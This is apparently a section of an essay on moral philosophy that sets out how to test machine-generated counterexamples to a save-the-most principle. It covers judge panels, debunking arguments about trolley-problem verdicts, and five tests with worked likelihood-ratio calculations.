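An opponent could argue that the case is misleading, for example because the text describes the heavy man's family at length and never mentions the families of the people on the track. A general warning about bias probably wouldn't be enough, since philosophers who already knew about framing effects were still susceptible to them. When a reader asked Schwitzgebel whether explaining order effects to philosophers would help, he said it might reduce the effects or might increase them by making people more anxious to be consistent.

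The evidence on whether arguments change people's verdicts is mixed. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite studies in which a compelling counterargument sometimes changed people's moral beliefs. Horvath describes an experiment by Wysocki that asked whether someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock knows what time it is. Arguments for and against had no significant effect on people's answers. In the study by Krügel and colleagues, a bare recommendation changed verdicts on Push a great deal, so an opponent might sway judges without giving them any good reason.

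The opponent should have to identify a particular sentence or omission in the case and supply a corrected version. The case's defender should get a reply of the same length. Some judges should see neither the objection nor the reply, so that the team can tell what effect the exchange had.

Letting judges discuss the case could also help, because one of them may notice a fact that the others missed, but discussion can also spread errors. If all 25 judges follow the first confident speaker, the panel will be wrong 35% of the time, as often as a single judge, instead of 6%. Judges should give private verdicts before any discussion, and exchanging written reasons seems safer than talking in a group.

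### New judges and how much agreement to require

The final judges shouldn't have taken part in the search, since the program may have learned what sways the people who did. But a new panel stays independent only if the team doesn't repeatedly submit cases to it. Even if each mistaken case has only a 6% chance of winning a majority, there is a 52% chance that at least one of 12 will, so the team should report how many submissions failed.

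The team could also require more than a simple majority, but the panel can then miss real counterexamples. Suppose a case really does refute the principle and each judge has a 70% chance of seeing why. A majority of 25 judges will reject the principle's answer about 98% of the time. If the rule requires at least 23 of the 25 to reject it, the panel will accept the counterexample less than 1% of the time.

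Some moral mistakes are visible only to a minority at first. A panel chosen when nearly everyone accepted slavery would have rejected good counterexamples to the principles that supported it. When a panel splits, it would be better to record the split and the minority's reasons than to treat the case as a failed counterexample.

### A worked protocol

Suppose a program submits the version of Push in which Carl has promised to keep the heavy worker safe. The program's developers claim that it refutes the save-the-most principle. A separate team could test it like this:

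| Step | What happens | Error it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Register | The team records the principle, the program's text, and how many cases the program has tried and submitted | Mistaking a lucky find for strong evidence |
| 2. Check | Two philosophers separately work out what the principle implies and list the facts of the case | Testing something the principle doesn't imply |
| 3. Rewrite | Four writers who haven't seen the program's text write plain versions from the list | Wording the program chose for its effect |
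| 4. Recruit | The team finds 400 lay people who took no part in the search | Quirks of the judges used in the search |
| 5. First verdict | Each judge reads one of the five versions before any other case, without learning the principle, and privately says what Carl should do and why. Questions about the facts follow | Order effects, copying, misreading and loyalty to a theory |
| 6. Second verdict | A week later, half the judges reread their version and half read another, all with new names | Treating a passing answer as a settled one |
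| 7. Objection | Half the judges read an opponent's objection and a reply, and everyone judges again | Defects in the case that judges missed |
| 8. Comparison | Judges see the case beside a version without the promise, judge both, and say whether the promise matters | Inconsistencies that judges would want to correct |
| 9. Record | The team publishes every result, using labels it defined before step 5 | Choosing the most convenient result afterwards |

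The pair test would use separate judges, so that comparing the two versions couldn't affect their answers.

Suppose 75% of judges who read the program's text say Carl should do nothing, compared with an average of 59% for the four plain versions. The 16-point gap is recorded as an effect of wording, and only judges who read a plain version are counted in later stages. A week later, 58% of them say Carl should do nothing. At the objection stage, the figure is 51% among judges who read the objection and 57% among those who didn't. In the side-by-side comparison, it is 49%.

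The team would record this answer as "contested" if they had decided to call an answer "rejected" when at least 60% of the judges opposed it at every stage, "upheld" when no more than 40% did, and "contested" otherwise. The philosophers would then read the judges' reasons, including what they said about the promise.

If 400 judges each give five verdicts, counting the comparison as two, at 25 cents a verdict, testing one case would cost at most $500. Testing the program's 50 best cases would cost up to $25,000, plus the cost of the pair tests and the wages of the writers, philosophers and opponents.

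## How exploitation could be told apart from refutation

All 400 judges on a panel could reject a principle's answer at every stage and still be wrong, if the same irrelevant feature swayed them all. Someone who suspects this needs a debunking explanation, which traces the judges' verdict to that feature. Such an explanation is easy to make up but much harder to prove.

### The form of a debunking argument

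Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives these arguments a simple structure. Adapted to a search for counterexamples, it runs:

1. Feature X caused the judges to reject the principle's answer.
2. X doesn't bear on whether the answer is right.
3. So the rejection is no evidence against the principle.

Kahane calls the first premise causal and the second epistemic. Both are clearly true of someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. They are also true of a doting mother who admires what her son does but would have admired the opposite just as much.

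A debunking argument works only if its causal premise shows that a cause unrelated to a belief's truth left no room for a relevant one. Every belief has some unrelated causes. As Kahane says, Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that is no reason to doubt relativity. Suppose the smell of the bread made a judge read more slowly and so notice Carl's promise. The smell would partly explain the verdict, but the judge would still have responded to the promise.

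Kahane also points out that debunking arguments may apply to the beliefs on both sides of a dispute. If one irrelevant feature explains why people reject pushing, another might explain why some accept it.

### Greene and Singer on Push

The psychologist Joshua Greene gave the best-known debunking argument about trolley cases. He argues that people condemn pushing because the thought of killing someone with their bare hands provokes a strong emotional response, while the thought of throwing a switch doesn't. Singer adds that this response is inherited from ancestors who could hurt each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, and that we inherited no such response to diverting trains. He sees no moral importance in whether a way of killing has been possible for a million years or only a century or two.

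Some of the early evidence for the causal premise didn't hold up. Singer relied partly on a finding that people who approved of acts like pushing took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome an emotion. In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, Berker (2009) objected that the averages included cases such as pushing a hated boss off a building, which nearly everyone condemned quickly. Without such cases, the difference disappeared. In a reply he calls a work in progress, *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, Greene (2010) accepted that those response times didn't support the theory, but cited a later experiment that did.

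Greene's better evidence comes from a 2009 experiment reprinted with Greene (2016), in *Solving the Trolley Problem*. Participants read one of four versions of Push, in which Joe can save five workmen by killing a sixth who is wearing a heavy backpack:

| How Joe makes the workman fall | Said it was acceptable |
|---|---|
| Pushes him by hand | 31% |
| Pushes him with a pole | 33% |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch beside him | 59% |
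| Opens a trapdoor with a distant switch | 63% |

*Personal force* mattered, but touching the workman and distance made no significant difference. An agent uses personal force when the force that hits the victim comes from the agent's own muscles. The researchers also asked participants what they thought would really happen if Joe acted. Allowing for these expectations reduced the difference between Switch and Push by only about 10%.

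Even this supports only part of the causal premise. In the pole case, 67% of people rejected the sacrifice, compared with 41% in the nearby trapdoor case. If personal force never makes anyone more willing to kill, it explains 26 of every 67 rejections in the pole case, or 39%. The other 61% would have happened without it, so debunking them requires a different explanation.

*Defending Moral Judgment* generalizes this point into a dilemma for debunkers: an influence on our moral beliefs can be clearly defective or substantial, but not both. Framing, for example, is defective but too weak to discredit a large class of beliefs. That may be a good defence of moral judgment in general, but a search for counterexamples would look for the exceptions, where a clearly defective influence strongly affects a judgment.

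### Berker's objection

Berker, like Bedke, points out that the second premise needs a moral judgment. Berker argues that once Greene and Singer have made that judgment, the neuroscience adds nothing. We would have the same reason to discount a reaction to personal force if it came from calm reflection instead of emotion. Berker also rejects the suggestion that emotional reactions are unreliable mental shortcuts, because we can identify a shortcut's mistakes only if we already know the right answers.

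Opponents of utilitarianism can also deny that they object to pushing itself. Berker describes a case of Frances Kamm's in which five people are sitting on a giant turntable in the trolley's path. You can push the turntable to swing them clear, but this will crush a bystander. Kamm thinks this is permissible, though it also involves killing someone with a push. Opponents can in turn accuse people who only count lives of ignoring something important about the separateness of persons.

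Singer grants that Greene's data can't prove any moral view without further argument. Greene agrees that a moral premise is needed, but denies that this makes the science useless. For example, research suggests that a defendant's race affects jury decisions in death penalty cases. To conclude that some of those decisions are unfair, we also need the premise that race should make no difference. But without the research, we might not know that the juries were unfair. *Debunking Moral Beliefs* makes similar use of research on implicit racial bias.

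Greene's reply works when both sides accept the premise that a factor is morally irrelevant. Nobody thinks that the smell of bread makes killing worse, so an experiment showing that it changed people's verdicts would discredit those verdicts. Berker's objection applies when the premise is in dispute, as it is when judges object to using the heavy man as a means. Personal force is closer to the bread example, since Greene says that almost everyone considers it irrelevant, and Berker agrees that killing someone with bare hands is no worse in itself than killing from a distance.

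We can agree that a feature is irrelevant and still not know which verdict is wrong. Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, note that people might be too sensitive to personal involvement in Push, or not sensitive enough to the killing when there is little personal involvement, as in Switch. Kumar and Campbell (2012), in *On the Normative Significance of Experimental Moral Psychology*, similarly argue that Greene's research, if accurate, undermines attempts to reconcile the two verdicts. Cushman and Greene (2011) quote a participant who felt "fooled" because killing by pulling a line had seemed more passive. That person apparently thought the lenient verdict was the mistake. If it was, the case against the save-the-most principle is stronger than before, because its answer in Switch would be wrong too.

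In *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, Greene (2014) argues that a better understanding of moral psychology favours some forms of consequentialism. As Dale and Gawronski explain it, his argument is that conscious reasoning is more trustworthy than emotion on unfamiliar problems, and that utilitarian verdicts come from conscious reasoning. They think the evidence for the second claim is poor, partly because trolley experiments can't distinguish people who care about consequences from people who just prefer to act.

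### Five tests

A team that suspects a machine-found case could test it in five ways. Two of the tests concern its wording.

The *redescription test* repeats the panel's comparison between the program's text and plain versions by other writers. A case passes if most of the rejection remains in the plain versions. Teams could start from the style of *Moral judgment reloaded* (Christensen, Flexas and colleagues, 2014), which revised 46 published dilemmas to control their length, style and question format. But people's emotional arousal in response to the revised dilemmas still depended on facts such as personal force and intention, which plain wording leaves in place.

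The writers also have to keep the original setting. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014), moving a trolley problem to a more familiar context reversed the effect of the agent's role on people's verdicts. Changing the setting can therefore produce a different case instead of a neutral description of the same one.

The *pressure test* applies the earlier rewording experiment to a single case, comparing a random wording with the best of 10 and the best of 1,000. If the facts explain the rejection, the rejection rate should already be high for the random wording and rise only a little. A rise from 35% to 75% would suggest that the wording is responsible for much of the rejection. The test doesn't suit the search for facts, because a genuine counterexample may be so rare that it turns up only after a long search.

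In the *disclosure test*, the team tells judges what may have swayed them and asks whether they stand by their verdict. According to Cushman and Greene, people who recognize that personal force influenced them often reject it as irrelevant. Judges who do this supply the second premise of the debunking argument, so the researcher doesn't have to impose it. But a factor can keep influencing judges even after they reject it.

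The *transfer test* puts the suspect feature into cases about unrelated principles, including principles that judges firmly accept. Most people agree that doctors shouldn't take bribes to move patients up a waiting list. Suppose a doctor refuses a bribe from a man who is carrying warm bread home to his daughter, and the story describes the smell at length. If judges become less sure that the doctor was right, the bread probably weakens support for any answer that disappoints the man carrying it.

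Relevant features can also affect many principles. A promise, for example, can be a reason against many kinds of acts. Berker discusses a similar problem with brain scans. Suppose the part of the brain that is active when people commit an obvious logical fallacy is also active when they judge that killing infants is wrong. That would be no reason to reject the judgment unless it rests on the same fallacy. In the transfer test, too, we have to check that the feature misleads people in the same way in both cases.

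In the *prediction test*, judges state their reasons, and someone uses those reasons to predict their verdicts on new cases. A judge who rejects pushing because of Carl's promise should object less if the heavy man releases Carl from it, or if Carl made the same promise to the nine workers. These predictions should be more accurate than guesses based on how often the judge says no.

New cases are needed because people can reach the same verdict for different reasons. Dale and Gawronski imagine two people who approve of diverting the trolley. One approves only if it saves five people, while the other would approve even if it saved just one, so only the first is responding to the number of lives. But a reason can accurately predict verdicts on new cases without being a good reason. For example, "Joe would be using his own muscles" would have predicted the results of Greene's experiment well.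 A failed prediction isn't decisive either, since judges can't always state their reasons.

### Combining the results

One can combine the tests using *likelihood ratios*. A test result's likelihood ratio is

P(result | genuine) / P(result | spurious)

or how probable the result is if the rejection is genuine, divided by how probable it is if the rejection is spurious. Multiplying the odds that a case is genuine by this ratio gives the new odds.

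Suppose half of all spurious rejections come from wording and half from an irrelevant feature of the situation, and cases pass the tests at these invented rates:

| Test | Genuine | Spurious: wording | Spurious: situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redescription | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Pressure | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Disclosure | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Transfer | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Prediction | 60% | 20% | 50% |

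Spurious cases pass the redescription test 45% of the time on average, so passing it has a likelihood ratio of 80/45, or about 1.8. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for all five tests gives about 17.

That figure is too high because the tests aren't independent. The redescription and pressure tests both detect bias in the wording. Half of all spurious cases pass the pressure test, but the share rises to 73% among those that have already passed redescription, because the rejection in most of these remaining cases comes from the situation rather than the wording. The pressure test therefore contributes a ratio of only about 1.1 after redescription, compared with 1.6 on its own.

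If the tests are independent within each column, the chance of passing all five is the product of the column's entries. That chance is 21.5% for genuine cases, 0.06% for the wording column and 5.1% for the situation column. The two spurious columns average 2.6%, so passing all five tests has a likelihood ratio of 21.5/2.6, or about 8.3.

In the earlier example, about 4% of rejected cases were genuine, which is odds of 1 to 22. Passing all five tests would raise a case's chance of being genuine to 27%, but treating the tests as independent would incorrectly give 44%. If we initially thought the chance was 50%, passing all five would raise it to 89%.

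These figures are still too optimistic if some judges respond to a relevant feature but give it too much weight. Those judges would pass the tests about as often as judges who weigh it correctly.

The pass rates would also be hard to measure. A team could estimate the rates in the wording column by asking writers to slant the wording of cases in which everyone agrees on the answer. But it could estimate the rates in the situation column only if people agreed on which features of situations are irrelevant, which raises Berker's objection again.

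### Objections to the tests

A warning about bias is itself a frame, since judges who read that the bread may have influenced them might change their answers just because the researchers seem to expect it. To check for this, researchers could give some judges a sham warning about a harmless detail, such as the colour of the train. If rejection falls from 75% to 50% after the real warning and to 70% after the sham one, general doubt probably explains 5 of the 25 points. Another group could be warned that the number of lives at stake may have distracted them from the man on the bridge.

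These controls don't fully answer the objection. The other 20 points could come from judges recognizing a mistake or deferring to the researchers about what is relevant. Asking judges to decide for themselves whether the bread matters should reduce the deference, but it still draws their attention to the bread.

A program could also learn to pass any fixed set of tests. If someone submits 100 spurious cases at the rates in the example, two or three should pass all five tests by luck, even before the program learns from the results. The team can limit submissions and keep changing the writers, the warnings and the new cases used for prediction, but changing these details doesn't help with a bias that all the tests tend to miss. In the example, the situation causes the rejection in 99% of the spurious cases that pass. Training a program on cases that pass would therefore push it towards the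 errors that are hardest to detect.

The tests may also reject genuine moral insights. Some people in 1850 might have realized that slavery was wrong only after reading a vivid account of one enslaved person's life. If they had read a plain summary instead, many might have approved of slavery as before, and the account would have failed the redescription test. The team could instead let judges read the vivid version, wait a week, and then give them a plain version of a similar case. Judges who learned something from the vivid case should recognize the same reason in the plain one. Some genuine insights may not carry over even then, and the team would wrongly discard them.

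Unfamiliar cases raise a related problem. Dale and Gawronski describe Greene as holding that we should rely less on emotional responses when evolution, culture and personal experience haven't prepared us for a problem. Most cases that a program invents would probably count as unfamiliar. If we discounted judges' intuitions about all of them, we would protect the save-the-most principle before testing it. *Neurons and normativity* (Dale, 2020) criticizes Greene's notion of unfamiliarity. It seems better to test unfamiliar cases carefully than to dismiss them.

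Finally, someone defending a principle can call every unwelcome case manipulation. A defender of the save-the-most principle could blame the bread, then the word "kill", then personal force, and always find another feature to blame. To be taken seriously, the defender should name a feature, predict what will happen without it, and accept that any remaining rejection needs another explanation. The defender should also apply the same standard to cases that help the principle. If extra options discredit a verdict against pushing, they should equally discredit the verdicts of people who approved of pushing after reading the six-option version.

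These rules expose a defender who keeps changing the charge, but a defender who consistently denies that promises, trust or being used as a means ever matter holds a moral view that the tests can't refute. Critics then have to argue that those things do matter, and verdicts on the disputed case alone can't settle that argument.

### Two cases against the save-the-most principle

In the Pharmacy case, five hospital patients will die without transplants. A sixth, who is recovering from a broken leg, is a suitable donor for all five. A technician can type a fatal dose into the machine that prepares the sixth patient's medicine. That patient would die painlessly, the five would live, and nobody would ever find out. The save-the-most principle implies that the technician ought to give the dose.

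In the Pole case, a program rewrites the trapdoor version of Push so that Joe shoves the workman off the bridge with a pole. It also adds a paragraph about his fingers slipping along the railing.

Suppose a defender of the principle says that judges reject killing the patient because they imagine themselves in the hospital bed, and reject killing the workman because of personal force. The results might look like this:

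| Test | Pharmacy | Pole |
|---|---|---|
| Redescription | Rejection falls from 83% to 80%: passes | Falls from 74% to 67%: passes |
| Pressure | Best of 1,000 wordings adds 4 points: passes | Adds 8 points: passes |
| Disclosure | Falls 2 points more than after a sham warning: passes | Falls 18 points more: fails |
| Transfer | Hospital beds don't weaken answers that judges firmly accept: passes | Personal force does: fails |
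| Prediction | Stated reasons predict new verdicts: passes | They don't: fails |

The transfer test for the Pole case uses a scenario in which a rescuer has to break someone's arm to save that person's life, which hardly anyone would object to. If judges are less comfortable when the rescuer pulls the person free by hand than when he uses a winch, personal force is affecting their verdict where it shouldn't matter.

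The prediction test gives different results for the Pharmacy and Pole cases. In the Pharmacy case, judges say that the patient came to the hospital for treatment and the technician would be using him for parts. This reason correctly predicts that they will object less if the patient knows about the five and asks to die for them. In the Pole case, judges say that Joe would be using the workman as a means. But Joe also uses him as a means in the trapdoor version, which 59% of Greene's participants accepted, compared with 33% for the pole, so that reason can't explain the difference.

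If we start with a 50% chance that each case is genuine, the rates in the example raise that chance to 89% for the Pharmacy case and lower it to 20% for the Pole case. Someone who still thinks the technician ought to enter the fatal dose can say that judges gave too much weight to the patient's trust, and the tests can't rule that out. But that person can no longer attribute the judges' response to the wording, and has little support for attributing it to the hospital bed.

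The low score for the Pole case isn't enough to defend the principle either, because 41% of people in Greene's experiment rejected the sacrifice even when Joe only had to open a trapdoor beside the workman. Critics of the principle should leave out the pole and the paragraph about the workman's fingers, and ask the people who still reject the sacrifice for their reasons.
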